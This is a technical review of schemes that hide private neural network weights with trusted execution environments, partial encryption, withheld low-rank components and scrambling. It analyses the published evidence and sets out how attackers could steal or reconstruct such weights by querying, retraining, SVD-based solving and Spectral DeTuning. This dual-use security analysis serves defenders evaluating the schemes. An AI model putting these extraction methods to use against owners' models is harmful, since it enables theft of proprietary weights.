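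Attention, the step in which a language model relates words to one another, breaks the masking. It multiplies two sets of features, the queries $q$ and the keys $k$, and both depend on the input. With masks $r_q$ and $r_k$, the graphics card would compute

$$(q + r_q)(k + r_k) = qk + q\,r_k + r_q\,k + r_q r_k.$$

The TEE can prepare only the last term in advance, and removing the two middle terms takes as much work as the original multiplication. Li and colleagues therefore train the model to replace some attention steps with a simpler form that multiplies features only by fixed weights.

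This repair may undo the design's main advantage. The simpler form has its own weight matrices, which run on the graphics card. The masks hide the features passing through these matrices, but not the matrices themselves. If the owner trains them on private data along with everything else, as the training objective suggests, the exposed part is no longer public.

In their main experiment, Li and colleagues use the term "large language models" for vision transformers, which classify images. The slices did 0.089% of the arithmetic on average with almost no loss of accuracy, but Li and colleagues report no theft attack on these models. The only language model they attacked was BART, on three tests with two possible answers each. The attacker averaged 55.5% against TEESlice, 56.1% in the black-box setting and 81.5% with no protection. BART has well under a billion weights, so the result supports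 the principle but doesn't show that the design works at the scale of current language models.

### When a small secret share is enough

TEESlice protects the model far better than the earlier schemes while hiding far less of it, so the encryption ratio alone can't explain its success. Security depends on whether the attacker already has the exposed part. If so, the attacker could run any attack on the exposed weights using a downloaded copy of them and the same queries. As long as the features stay hidden, the plaintext weights therefore give the attacker no advantage, and the scheme meets the usual security condition by construction.

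A company that sells a private LoRA adapter for an open language model trains its secret weights separately from the public ones. In a model with 32 blocks and matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, rank-8 adapters on two matrices per block hold about 4.2 million weights, or 0.06% of a model with seven billion. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) describes a system that keeps the adapter secret and assumes the public base model needs no confidentiality. Ahn and colleagues also encrypt adapters, but for a secret base model.

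The adapter has to stay separate from the base weights. Owners often add $AB$ to them to make the model run faster, but an attacker can recover $AB$ by subtracting the public weights. Encrypting half of each merged matrix wouldn't help much. The attacker could still get about 8.4 million entries of $AB$ from the other half. Because $AB$ depends on only 66,000 numbers, the attacker could then calculate the hidden entries, unless rounding had made the differences too inaccurate.

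Even if an adapter is perfectly hidden, an attacker can try to copy it by querying the model, and a public base model makes this easier. In *StolenLoRA*, Wang, Teng and colleagues (2025) copied LoRA adapters for an image classifier using only queries, with images they generated from the class names. With 10,000 queries and the same public model as the victim, their best copy reached 96.6% of the victim's accuracy. With a different public model, the best copy reached 76%. An owner would have to limit queries as well as hide the weights.

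A second drawback is that the owner has to plan for TEESlice before training. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a rival scheme, criticises such split designs for needing a carefully designed architecture and extra training. An owner who has already trained all the weights of an open model on private data can't simply cut slices out of it and would have to start again from the frozen public version.

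The condition fails for a company that has trained a large model from scratch. Nobody else has its weights, so any weights the company exposes are new to the attacker, and only a retraining attack can show how much they help. The company could build on someone else's open model instead, but then the slices would have to supply the whole difference in ability between that model and the company's own. The experiments show that small slices can adapt a public network to sort images into a hundred classes or fewer. These results are no reason to think that slices making up a fraction of a percent of a model could hold what a company gains by spending far more on training than the open model's makers did.

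## TT-SEAL: partial encryption of compressed networks

An owner who has trained every weight privately still has to choose which ones to encrypt, and may want to compress the network to fit a small device. Compression leaves fewer weights to encrypt, but each one matters more. In February 2026, Min and colleagues published TT-SEAL, which partially encrypts networks compressed by tensor-train decomposition. They report that encrypting between 4.89% and 15.92% of the compressed weights protects a network about as well as encrypting all of them. But they tested this with the same attack they had used to decide how much to encrypt, and their attacker had no public model.

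### Tensor-train decomposition

A tensor is a table of numbers with any number of dimensions. The weights of a convolution layer form a tensor with four: the output channel, the input channel, and the height and width of the kernel. Tensor-train decomposition replaces this table with a chain of smaller tables called cores. Multiplying the right piece of each core gives back one weight:

$$w\approx C_1(i_1)\,C_2(i_2)\cdots C_d(i_d).$$

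Here $w$ is the weight at position $i_1$ in the first dimension, $i_2$ in the second and so on. Each $C_k(i_k)$ is a matrix with $r_{k-1}$ rows and $r_k$ columns. The numbers $r_k$ are called ranks, and $r_0$ and $r_d$ equal 1 so that the product is a single number. If dimension $k$ has $n_k$ positions, core $k$ holds $r_{k-1}n_kr_k$ numbers. The chain therefore holds $\sum_{k=1}^{d} r_{k-1}n_kr_k$ numbers in total, while the full table holds $n_1 \times n_2 \times \dots \times n_d$.

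Take a layer with 64 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 by 3 kernels. It has 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 36,864 weights. With ranks of 8, 8 and 3, the chain looks like this:

| Core | Size | Weights | Share of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output channels | 1 × 64 × 8 | 512 | 10.9% |
| Input channels | 8 × 64 × 8 | 4,096 | 87.4% |
| Kernel height | 8 × 3 × 3 | 72 | 1.5% |
| Kernel width | 3 × 3 × 1 | 9 | 0.2% |

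The four cores contain 4,689 numbers in total, about an eighth of the layer's original 36,864 weights. The cores differ greatly in size, but every weight in the layer depends on all four. If an attacker replaces the nine numbers in the last core with random ones, all the weights come out wrong.

In *Tensorizing Neural Networks* (2015), Novikov, Podoprikhin and colleagues used the method on fully connected layers, where every input is linked to every output. They shrank one such layer of a VGG network by a factor of up to 200,000, and the whole network by a factor of up to seven. They also note that different cores can give the same weights. For example, doubling every number in one core and halving every number in the next leaves the weights unchanged.

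### Redundancy and the encryption ratio

Compression works because trained networks have many more weights than they need. In *Predicting Parameters in Deep Learning*, Denil, Shakibi and colleagues (2013) trained only some of a network's weights and calculated the rest from those. In the best case, they predicted more than 95% of the weights without losing accuracy. On CIFAR-10, training 25% of a convolutional network's weights and predicting the rest had almost no effect on its accuracy.

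Their explanation starts with filters applied to images. The weights in these filters usually change smoothly from one pixel to the next, so each is close to a weighted average of its neighbours. For deeper layers, which lack this smoothness, they predicted the weights from correlations between the layer's inputs. These predictions don't carry over automatically from one network to another. *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) notes that both the predictors and the choice of weights to learn depend on the task.

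Redundancy may let a thief predict encrypted weights from readable ones, but it can also let an owner leave dispensable weights readable without giving much away. SEAL encrypts whole kernels, so a thief can't predict a weight from neighbouring pixels in the same kernel. It leaves the half of each layer with the smallest weights readable because its designers expected those weights to reveal little.

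Min and colleagues tested whether SEAL's selection rule still works after compression, using an ordinary and a compressed version of ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. For the ordinary version, the substitute model's accuracy fell to the black-box baseline once they encrypted about 50% of the weights. For the compressed version, its accuracy was still above the baseline with more than 90% encrypted.

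The result for the ordinary network agrees with what Zuo and colleagues found, which suggests that their measurement is reproducible. The attack was nearly the same as theirs, with 5,000 starting images and random numbers in place of the encrypted weights, so the agreement isn't evidence that SEAL would survive a stronger attack.

Min and colleagues attribute SEAL's failure on the compressed network to density. Compression has already removed the dispensable weights, so any the owner leaves unencrypted are informative. This is plausible, but SEAL also ranks weights by size, which is partly arbitrary in a tensor-train network because an owner can double one core and halve the next without changing what the network computes. Some of the failure may therefore come from the ranking. Comparing SEAL with a random choice of weights at the same encryption ratios would have helped to separate the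 two explanations.

### How TT-SEAL chooses the cores

TT-SEAL encrypts whole cores. It scores each core by how strongly the network reacts to small changes in it. The score of a core is

$$I=\frac{\sqrt{\text{average of }(g^2+h^2)}}{\mu}.$$

Here $g$ is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the core, and $h$ is the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the network's outputs, which are class probabilities. Size means the square root of the sum of squared entries. The average is over images held back from training. Dividing by $\mu$, the average size of the cores in the same layer, is meant to make layers comparable.

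The gradient of the loss takes one backward pass through the network, but the gradient of the outputs would normally take one pass per class. Min and colleagues instead weight the outputs by a random vector, add them up and compute the gradient of the sum in one pass. Averaging over one to four random vectors is usually accurate enough.

Dividing by the average core size still leaves the scores dependent on each core's arbitrary scale. Suppose a layer has two cores, each with size 1 and gradient size 1, so both score 1. Multiplying the first core by 4 and dividing the second by 4 leaves the network unchanged, but the gradients become 0.25 and 4, the average core size becomes 2.125, and the scores become 0.12 and 1.88. The decomposition software may set the scale by a consistent convention, but the scores would still partly reflect that convention.

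Having scored the cores, the owner decides how much total importance to encrypt:

1. Sort the cores from the least to the most important.
2. Encrypt the first half of the list, then train a substitute model as an attacker would.
3. If the substitute's accuracy is no more than three points above the black-box baseline ($\delta$ = 3%), try encrypting fewer cores. Otherwise, try more.
4. Keep halving the range until the shortest sufficient stretch of the list is found.
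5. Add up the importances in that stretch. The total is the threshold.

The thresholds were 0.44 for ResNet-18, 0.79 for MobileNetV2 and 0.65 for VGG-16, apparently as fractions of each network's total importance. The owner then looks for the set of cores that contains the fewest weights while the cores' importances still add up to at least the threshold.

Consider three cores with 100, 40 and 10 weights, importances of 5, 4 and 2, and a threshold of 6. No core is important enough alone. These are the combinations that reach the threshold:

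| Encrypted cores | Total importance | Encrypted weights |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 10 | 6 | 50 |
| 100 and 10 | 7 | 110 |
| 100 and 40 | 9 | 140 |
| All three | 11 | 150 |

Of these combinations, the pair of smaller cores has the fewest weights to encrypt, 50 of the 150, or a third. With dozens of cores there are too many combinations to list, so TT-SEAL uses dynamic programming. It goes through the cores one at a time and, for each possible total, keeps only the combination with the fewest weights.

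### Encryption ratios and running time

Min and colleagues built a small processor on an FPGA and ran three compressed networks on it. The figures in the table are theirs, except those in the row marked as recalculated.

| | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights after compression | 1.83 million | 447,000 | 1.51 million |
| Weights encrypted | 89,685 | 71,268 | 97,513 |
| Encryption ratio | 4.89% | 15.92% | 6.46% |
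| Decryption's share of running time, everything encrypted | 58% | 41.8% | 39% |
| The same share, recalculated | 37% | 30% | 28% |
| Decryption's share of running time, TT-SEAL | 2.76% | 6.15% | 2.42% |

MobileNetV2 needs the highest encryption ratio. Min and colleagues think this is because it has fewer weights and more fragmented cores, which spread importance more evenly. Its heavy use of 1 by 1 kernels may matter too. *Tensor Decomposition for Model Reduction in Neural Networks* (2023) explains that decomposing a 1 by 1 layer directly just gives a low-rank matrix, the product of two narrow ones. The layer therefore lacks the small height and width cores of a 3 by 3 layer, which take little computation to encrypt.

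The drop from 58% to 2.76% on ResNet-18 looks larger than it is. TT-SEAL takes 4.87% as long to decrypt the weights as full encryption does, and that time is 2.76% of the total. Let $D$ be the time for full decryption and $R$ the time for everything else. Then

$$\frac{0.0487D}{0.0487D+R}=0.0276,$$

which gives $D = 0.58R$. So the 58% compares decryption with the rest of the work, while the 2.76% compares it with the total. Measured against the total, full decryption takes 0.58/1.58, or about 37%. The same correction fits the other two networks. TT-SEAL therefore shortens the total running time by about 35% on ResNet-18 and by about a quarter on the other two, compared with decrypting everything.

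Those savings also depend on decryption being slow. The processor runs at 100 MHz and its listed hardware blocks don't include an AES engine, so it probably decrypts in software. GuardNN's FPGA prototype, which had hardware AES engines, encrypted everything with far less overhead.

### The transfer tests

To test the protection, Min and colleagues made 10,000 adversarial examples on each substitute model and counted how many fooled the original network. In the simplest version of the test, any wrong answer counts as fooling it. The figures below are for changes of up to 8 in each pixel's colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. The first column gives the original network's error rate on unchanged images, which is the lowest score to expect.

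| Network | Unchanged images | White-box baseline | TT-SEAL | Black-box baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.51% | 98.8% | 13.82% | 13.83% |
| MobileNetV2 | 7.88% | 89.43% | 14.69% | 14.8% |
| VGG-16 | 7.85% | 15.02% | 9.34% | 8.64% |

On ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, the readable cores gave this attacker no help. The VGG-16 result is much weaker evidence, because the attack rarely worked even when the attacker had all the convolution weights. It fooled the original model only 15% of the time, or 26% with changes twice as large. The white-box attacker was at a slight disadvantage here, because Min and colleagues always encrypt the first and last layers.

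They also tried three kinds of targeted attack, in which the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance. Across all the networks, attack types and sizes of change to the input, TT-SEAL's score was never more than 1.5 points from the black-box baseline, and the average difference was 0.2 points. Seven other methods of making adversarial examples gave similar results. When they encrypted less than the required threshold, the attacks succeeded much more often.

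### The same attack for calibration and testing

The transfer tests mostly confirm the calibration of the thresholds and add little independent evidence. Min and colleagues set each threshold by encrypting cores until a particular attacker's substitute was about as accurate as the black-box substitute, then made the adversarial examples on substitutes trained by the same attacker. A substitute that has learned little more than the black-box one should be little better at fooling the original model. The seven extra methods vary how the attacker uses the substitute, but not how the attacker builds it.

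That attacker was fairly limited. It used Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA), as SEAL's attacker did, to expand 5,000 images to 45,000, and it trained for only ten passes over the data after each round of new images.

Other query attacks do much better than JBDA on CIFAR-10. In *MAZE* (2020), the original network scored 92.26% and a copy made with JBDA scored 25.11%. KnockoffNets, which queries the device with photographs from another public data set, produced a copy that scored 82.56%. The JBDA attacker started with 100 images, so the gap would probably be smaller with 5,000. *HODA* (2021) also found KnockoffNets significantly better, with 50,000 queries for each method.

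A better query method would help both the black-box attacker and the attacker with readable cores, so it could narrow or widen the gap between them. The owner would have to repeat the calibration to find out which. The published thresholds establish only that JBDA, with this training schedule, gains almost nothing from the readable cores.

The attackers also didn't start from a public model. They filled every encrypted core with random numbers, although public weights had helped defeat the shielding schemes that Zhang and colleagues tested. A public ResNet-18 wouldn't contain the missing cores, so an attacker would have to decompose it and might get cores on a different scale. But a layer's weights are a product of its cores, so if one core is missing, the weights depend linearly on it. The attacker can look for the core that, combined with the readable ones, comes closest to the public weights.

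Suppose a tiny layer has the weights (3, 4) in its first row and (6, 8) in its second. Its readable core is (3, 4), and its encrypted core holds the multipliers 1 and 2. The public model has (3.1, 3.9) and (6.2, 7.8) instead. The best fit for the first multiplier is

$$\frac{3.1\times3+3.9\times4}{3^2+4^2}=\frac{24.9}{25}=0.996,$$

and the second comes out at 1.992. The attacker has nearly the right core, although the public weights are off by up to 3.3%. In the larger example above, there would be 36,864 public weights to pin down at most 4,096 missing numbers. This would only work if the owner had trained the private model from the public one and kept most of the cores in a layer readable. Min and colleagues trained their original networks on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and don't mention a public starting point, so the attack might fail on those particular networks. An owner who fine-tunes a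 public model before compressing it should test for it.

Novikov and colleagues show that a layer's output is linear in each core when the others are fixed. So if the layer's inputs and outputs cross the memory bus unencrypted, an attacker who has all but one core can solve for the missing one, much as an attacker could solve for SEAL's hidden weights if the feature maps were readable.

Min and colleagues count only weights in the encryption overhead and don't describe any protection for feature maps. A chip with enough internal memory to hold the feature maps would not leak them. On other chips, TT-SEAL would have to encrypt them too, which would increase its running time.

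### Adding up importances

TT-SEAL assumes that any two sets of cores with the same total importance protect the network equally well. The calibration tests only sets made up of the least important cores, but the final set can be quite different.

If the cores still have 100, 40 and 10 weights but their importances are 2, 4 and 6, the calibration starts with the 100-weight core, which is the least important, and then adds the 40-weight core. If encrypting these two is enough to stop the attacker, the threshold is 2 + 4 = 6. Encrypting only the 10-weight core also reaches 6, with the fewest encrypted weights. The owner therefore ends up with 10 of the 150 weights encrypted, although the tested network had 140 encrypted.

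The final set never contains more weights than the tested set, because the tested set also meets the threshold and the program picks the set with the fewest weights. It also never contains more cores, because the tested set uses the least important cores, and it takes more of those to reach a given total. So if the assumption is wrong, the owner will probably encrypt too little.

Such errors seem likely. Encrypting one core already spoils every weight in its layer, so encrypting a second core in the same layer may do little extra damage, even though its full importance is added to the total. Two missing cores could also be much harder to recover than one, which would make the sum too low. Min and colleagues saw some of this when the substitute's accuracy sometimes rose slightly as they encrypted more cores. They attributed the increases to overlapping information between cores and random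 variation in training.

In language models, adding up the separate effects of removing groups of layers can give a poor estimate of their combined effect. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) measured how much the loss rose after such removals. Removing two nearby groups usually raised the loss by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone, and this effect faded once the groups were about ten layers apart. For the few groups that break the model on their own, the joint increase was far below the sum, because a model that has already failed can't get much worse. These results are only an analogy for TT-SEAL, because the experiments removed layers and measured the loss, whereas TT-SEAL's attacker retrains the network.

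An owner could settle the question by training one more substitute against the final set of encrypted cores. Min and colleagues may have done this, but their paper does not make it clear. They made the adversarial examples with substitutes trained at the calibration thresholds, where they had encrypted the least important cores first. If they tested with those sets of cores, the transfer results are for networks with more encryption than the 4.89–15.92% they report. Ren and colleagues avoid part of this problem because they define their target by the accuracy a network loses when all the chosen neurons are missing together.

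Owners of compressed networks may not need to risk leaving some weights unencrypted. SEAL's 50% rule would encrypt about 5.5 million of the 11 million weights in an ordinary ResNet-18. Encrypting all 1.83 million weights of the compressed version would encrypt a third as many and leave an attacker no readable weights.

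## Withholding the dominant low-rank part of each weight matrix

TT-SEAL encrypts some pieces of a network that its owner has already compressed. SLIP and LoREnc use similar mathematics to decide what to remove, but they keep the network at full size. From each weight matrix they subtract a part that accounts for much of the matrix's magnitude but can be stored in very few numbers. What remains is useless as it stands, but it may not stay that way. In a test on an image generator, ordinary fine-tuning recovered about three quarters of the lost score.

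### Splitting a matrix into components

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes a matrix as a sum of simple matrices, ordered from the strongest to the weakest:

$$W=\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top+\sigma_2u_2v_2^\top+\dots$$

Each $u$ is a list with one number per row of $W$, and each $v$ is a list with one number per column. Multiplying every entry of $u$ by every entry of $v$ gives a full-sized table, called a component. The singular value $\sigma$ sets its strength. The $u$'s are all at right angles to one another, and so are the $v$'s. A small example has singular values of 4 and 2:

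$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The stronger component accounts for 80% of the matrix's size, measured by the sum of squared entries (16 out of 20). If the owner hides it, a thief sees only the last table, in which every entry is wrong.

In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each component is stored as two vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the top four take 32,768 numbers, about 0.2% of the matrix's 16.8 million entries. The exposed matrix is still full size, but every entry is altered. Under SEAL, by contrast, a thief has some exact weights and lacks the others.

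### SLIP: a split between two computers

SLIP (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) is a Microsoft design for running a language model on a customer's device with help from a secure computer, such as a cloud server. The paper found that singular values fall off very quickly in important layers of several popular models, and that removing fewer than ten components from a single layer could raise perplexity from around 10 to the thousands. SLIP therefore keeps the top components of selected layers on the secure computer and gives the rest of the model to the device.

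For each layer split into a secret part $W^C$ and an exposed part $W^D$, SLIP masks the traffic as TEESlice does. The secure side adds a random mask $r$ to the layer's input $a$, and the device returns $W^D(a+r)$. The secure side then subtracts $W^Dr$, which it computed beforehand, adds its own result $W^Ca$ and applies the non-linear step. The masking does not reduce accuracy. Refael and colleagues estimate that the secure side does only 1.5% of the arithmetic for a simplified version of Llama 2 when SLIP withholds 50 components from each of 70 of the 224 layers.

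That figure leaves out computing $W^Dr$, which for 70 layers would take about 31% of the whole model's arithmetic if every mask were fresh. The estimate seems to assume that the secure side instead mixes 50 stored masks in new proportions each time. Saini and colleagues broke other designs that used this shortcut, and SLIP's security proof requires freshly random masks.

The delay estimate is also too low. Refael and colleagues allow 71 milliseconds for sending data between the device and the cloud, with a network delay of 35 milliseconds. But the layers run one after another, and each split layer needs its own exchange. Seventy delays of 35 milliseconds add up to about 2.5 seconds, before counting the time to send the data. SLIP would be far more practical with a TEE in the same machine, which Refael and colleagues also suggest.

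### What the security proof assumes

Refael and colleagues describe SLIP as provably secure. Their theorem applies to a thief who follows the protocol but records everything, and it holds only if the split is "safe", meaning that it meets the usual security condition for partial encryption. They hypothesize that every language model has such a split. The proof therefore shows that the masked traffic leaks nothing, but only experiments can test whether the exposed weights do.

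The proof doesn't fully cover even the traffic, because it treats every message as random numbers and some messages are sent unmasked. When the device handles the next layer alone, the secure side sends it the split layer's output without a mask. If the device also computed the layer before, the thief sees both the input and the output of the split layer and can solve for its weights. Refael and colleagues describe this attack on a version of SLIP with no masks. They recommend splitting every layer in a chosen block, so that the thief sees only the input to the first layer in the run of split layers and the output of the last. That is much harder to exploit, but the proof still doesn't apply to the unmasked messages.

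Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) restate the theory in a companion paper, *SLIP-SEC*. Their protocol masks the input to every layer after the first, which closes this gap but involves the secure side in every layer. They also defend against a device that returns false results, using the same random check as TEESlice (Freivalds' algorithm). With $L$ layers, $k$ check vectors and arithmetic modulo a prime $p$, a false result passes with probability at most $L/p^k$. For 70 layers, one check vector and a prime near two billion, that is about one in 30 million. Jain and colleagues still assume that the split is safe, and rely on the original paper for evidence.

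That evidence comes from one retraining test on Phi-2, a small language model. Refael and colleagues withheld components in five different configurations and fine-tuned each exposed copy for ten passes over Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Copies became easier to restore as the exposed share grew, and those with between 92% and 97.5% of the model exposed resisted restoration.

The attack may have been too weak to show whether withholding these components protects the model. It used LoRA, and an adapter can exactly replace 50 missing components only if its rank is at least 50. Many adapters have a much lower rank. For comparison, the attackers trained a randomised copy of Phi-2 in the same way. A small adapter can do little with a frozen matrix of random numbers, so this comparison is weak evidence of what a thief could achieve without the exposed weights.

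### How much the exposed matrix gives away

Refael and colleagues found one attack on their own design. If the owner withholds only the strongest component, the thief can run an SVD on the exposed matrix and find all the other $u$'s. The missing $u$ is at right angles to every one of them, and only one direction is. The same goes for the missing $v$. In the small example, the exposed matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

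has a single direction that it turns to zero, which is (1, 1). The hidden component must therefore be some multiple of a table of ones, and the thief has only that multiple left to find.

The paper suggests calculating the missing singular value from the matrix's trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. That doesn't work, because the exposed matrix's trace no longer includes the missing component. In the example, the calculation gives 2 − 2 = 0 instead of 4. But only one number per matrix is unknown, and a thief could easily tune it on a little text until the model's predictions improved.

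Refael and colleagues conclude that withholding two or more components is enough to prevent this. For a matrix of width $n$ with $k$ components withheld, they give each hidden direction $n-k+1$ degrees of freedom, or 4,047 for a width of 4,096 and 50 components. That count looks wrong, because the thief knows the other $n-k$ directions and each hidden direction is at right angles to all of them, which leaves it only $k$ degrees of freedom, or 50.

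The consequence is that a thief can narrow the search enormously. Let the columns of $N_u$ and $N_v$ span the directions that are missing from the exposed matrix on each side, both of which the thief can calculate. The hidden part must then have the form

$$W^C=N_uMN_v^\top,$$

where $M$ is an unknown table with $k$ rows and $k$ columns. For a square matrix with four components withheld, $M$ has 16 entries. The owner has hidden 32,768 numbers, but all except 16 of them follow from the matrix that the owner left exposed. In a language model with 224 such matrices, the thief would have 3,584 numbers to learn. With 50 components withheld, each matrix would leave 2,500 unknowns.

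Neither SLIP nor LoREnc reports a test of this attack, and several things could make it harder. Rounding the exposed weights to a few bits makes the missing directions less exact, so the thief would have to search a somewhat larger space. A matrix that is much longer than it is wide leaves more unknowns on one side. The thief also has to learn the remaining numbers in all the layers together. Still, an owner who plans to rely on either scheme should test it against this attack, because training a few thousand numbers takes far less data than fine-tuning a whole network.

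A thief could do even less work if the owner made the private model by fine-tuning a public one. The strongest components of the two models are probably nearly identical, so the thief could compute them from the public model and add them back.

### LoREnc: hiding the components in an adapter

LoREnc (Ahn et al., 2026) runs entirely on the device, without a cloud server. It is meant for companies that ship a secret base model with LoRA adapters that each tailor the model to one task.

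The owner subtracts the top four components, $L$, from each base matrix $W$ and ships only the remainder. The missing part then goes into every adapter, so that an adapter $BA$ becomes $BA+L$. To keep that from being readable too, the owner runs an SVD on the enlarged adapter and takes off its strongest four components. These are the restoration keys, which the device keeps in a TEE. The rest of the adapter goes into ordinary storage, after a random rotation that makes it look like any other adapter. When the model runs, the three parts add up to the fine-tuned matrix:

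$$(W-L)+\text{stored adapter}+\text{key}=W+BA.$$

A paying customer therefore gets the fine-tuned tasks but never the base model on its own. Ahn and colleagues found that, with the keys, image quality matched that of the original adapters on all five tasks they tried. The lock needs no training data, unlike NNSplitter's.

The keys are needed to compute every layer. If the TEE reads each layer's input from ordinary memory and writes the result back there, a thief can record both and solve for the key, as with SEAL's feature maps. SLIP uses masks to prevent this. LoREnc has no such step, and its scope excludes physical side channels and direct leaks of the key.

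### Spectral DeTuning

One of the attacks that Ahn and colleagues tested reconstructs a base model from several fine-tuned versions of it. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024) call it Spectral DeTuning in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*. It applies when a company keeps the base model private and releases only fine-tuned models with the adapters already added into the weights.

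Each released matrix is $W_i'=W+M_i$, where $W$ is the same in every version and $M_i$ is an adapter of low rank. The attacker estimates $W$ as follows:

1. Average the released matrices to get a first guess at $W$.
2. Subtract the guess from each released matrix, and keep only the strongest components of the difference as an estimate of that version's adapter.
3. Subtract each estimated adapter from its matrix and average what is left, which gives a better guess.
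4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Horwitz and colleagues first assume that the adapters have very low rank, then raise the assumed rank in stages, which makes the estimate more accurate. The attacker can also work out the adapters' ranks, because the difference between two released matrices has a rank no greater than the sum of their adapters' ranks. The attack does not require training data or running the model.

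With five Stable Diffusion adapters from an online marketplace, the recovered weights were typically within about a billionth of the true ones. Recovering the weights of Mistral-7B, a language model, required 8 to 12 versions, and a cluster of desktop graphics cards could do it in under five minutes. Averaging the versions without separating out the adapters was far less accurate.

Ahn and colleagues ran the attack on Stable Diffusion 1.5 protected by LoREnc, and the error in the recovered weights stayed high no matter how many versions the attacker had. Two simpler ways of making the key, at random or from the adapter alone, didn't protect the base.

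LoREnc's design nearly guarantees that it resists Spectral DeTuning, which finds what all the released versions have in common. Under LoREnc, these versions all lack nearly the same dominant components of the base model, so the attack can at best return the base model without them. The attacker already has this incomplete model, because the owner ships it as a file. An attacker who knows how LoREnc works would instead try to reconstruct the missing components.

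### Repairing Stable Diffusion

Ahn and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning could repair a model locked with LoREnc. They locked Stable Diffusion 1.5 at four strengths, trained each copy for one pass over 100 to 100,000 samples, and measured its CLIP score, which is 0.267 for the original model. The last two columns of the table give the recovered share, calculated from their scores, and the extra running time they measured for part of the network on a phone.

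| Components withheld per matrix | Locked | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples | Recovered share at 100,000 | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.146 | 0.193 | 0.242 | 0.249 | 87% | 0.2% |
| 4 (recommended) | 0.118 | 0.137 | 0.159 | 0.211 | 0.231 | 76% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 0.127 | 0.129 | 0.147 | 0.201 | 0.220 | 66% | 19.0% |
| 64 | 0.132 | 0.125 | 0.135 | 0.169 | 0.187 | 41% | 28.1% |

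At the recommended setting, an attacker with 10,000 samples recovered 62% of the lost score, and one with 100,000 recovered 76%. Ahn and colleagues write that LoREnc "consistently prevents meaningful" recovery and that performance stays far below the original even with 100,000 samples. The scores don't support the first claim, but they do show that an attacker needs more samples against LoREnc than against NNSplitter, whose protection failed after 1,000 samples in the same test.

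The result at 100,000 samples may also understate what a thief could achieve. Even NNSplitter's fully repaired copy slipped back to 0.251, so the training recipe seems to have held the score down. Measured against 0.251, the LoREnc copy had recovered about 85%. One pass over 100,000 samples is only about 3,100 training steps, and the attackers used one learning rate and stopped while the score was still rising with more data. A thief could train for longer on more images, since public collections hold far more than 100,000.

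The test has no black-box baseline, so it can't show exactly how much the exposed weights helped the attacker. They must have helped a lot, though, because 10,000 captioned pictures are far too few to train such a model from scratch.

The locked scores are a poor guide to how well each version resists repair. Withholding 1 or 64 components per matrix gave almost the same locked score, 0.125 and 0.132, and both copies produced useless images, so these results alone gave no reason to withhold more than one. But after repair with 10,000 samples, the copy missing 1 component scored 0.242 and the copy missing 64 scored 0.169.

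Withholding more components protects the model better but slows it down. The promised overhead of less than 1% holds for up to four components. With 16, the number of weights and calculations grew by less than 2%, but the running time on the phone rose by 19%, which Ahn and colleagues attribute to the phone's memory and software. With 64, the running time rose by 28%, and a thief with 100,000 samples still recovered about 41% of the score.

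The number of components that must be withheld also differs between models. On Sana-0.6B, a compact image generator, dogs and aeroplanes were still recognisable in the locked copy's pictures with four components withheld from each of 112 layers. Removing them required withholding 16 per layer. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to how densely information is packed in the small model. They report no repair test on Sana.

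### Language models

For language models, the evidence for LoREnc covers only the locked copy and the copy unlocked by an authorised adapter. Withholding four components per matrix raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 120 for GPT-2 and by 8,793 for Llama 3. The locked GPT-2 answered a prompt by repeating the word "a" between quotation marks. With an authorised adapter, perplexity did not increase.

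Those figures show that the locked models are broken, but zeroing a single super weight can also break a model. Ahn and colleagues didn't fine-tune either language model after locking it, and the higher-strength tests in their supplement are all on image generators. The closest substitute is the Phi-2 test for SLIP, but it used a different split and a limited attacker.

A language model might be harder to repair than Stable Diffusion because it holds more varied knowledge and takes more compute to fine-tune. It might also be easier, since a thief can use almost any text as training data. If the private model has no public relative, this method also lacks the guarantee that TEESlice gets from exposing only public weights. The altered matrices still contain everything the owner's training put there except the withheld components.

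## Scrambling the exposed weights instead of leaving them readable

SLIP and LoREnc hold back part of each matrix and leave a damaged remainder readable. Other designs put every private weight on the graphics card, but scramble the weights so that only the TEE should be able to restore them. If the scrambling held, an attacker would have no plaintext remainder to work with, and the TEE would need to store only a short key. Attackers have undone most of the scrambling methods that require little enough computation to be useful, and their recovered copies come within about a percentage point of the original model's accuracy.

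### Undoing a disguise cheaply

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) report in *Game of Arrows* that multiplying features by weight matrices makes up about two thirds of a language model's arithmetic, and attention about a quarter. Designers run both on the graphics card and keep the non-linear steps, which take less than 8%, in the trusted execution environment (TEE).

Each column of a weight matrix produces one output number. Suppose the input is (2, 1) and the private columns are (1, 4) and (3, 1). The correct outputs are 2 + 4 = 6 and 6 + 1 = 7. Before releasing the weights, the owner doubles the first column, triples the second and swaps them, so the graphics card holds (9, 3) and (2, 8). The card returns 21 and 12. The TEE swaps these back and divides by 2 and 3, which gives 6 and 7.

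For a matrix with 768 rows and columns, the graphics card does 589,824 multiplications per input, while the TEE does 768 divisions and some reordering. The key has 768 positions and 768 scaling numbers, about 0.26% as many numbers as the matrix.

Scrambling differs from encryption because the card has to compute with the scrambled weights. A processor can't multiply by AES ciphertext and get a useful answer, so it has to decrypt the weights first. Scrambling works only if it preserves the arithmetic relations between the weights, and an attacker can look for those relations.

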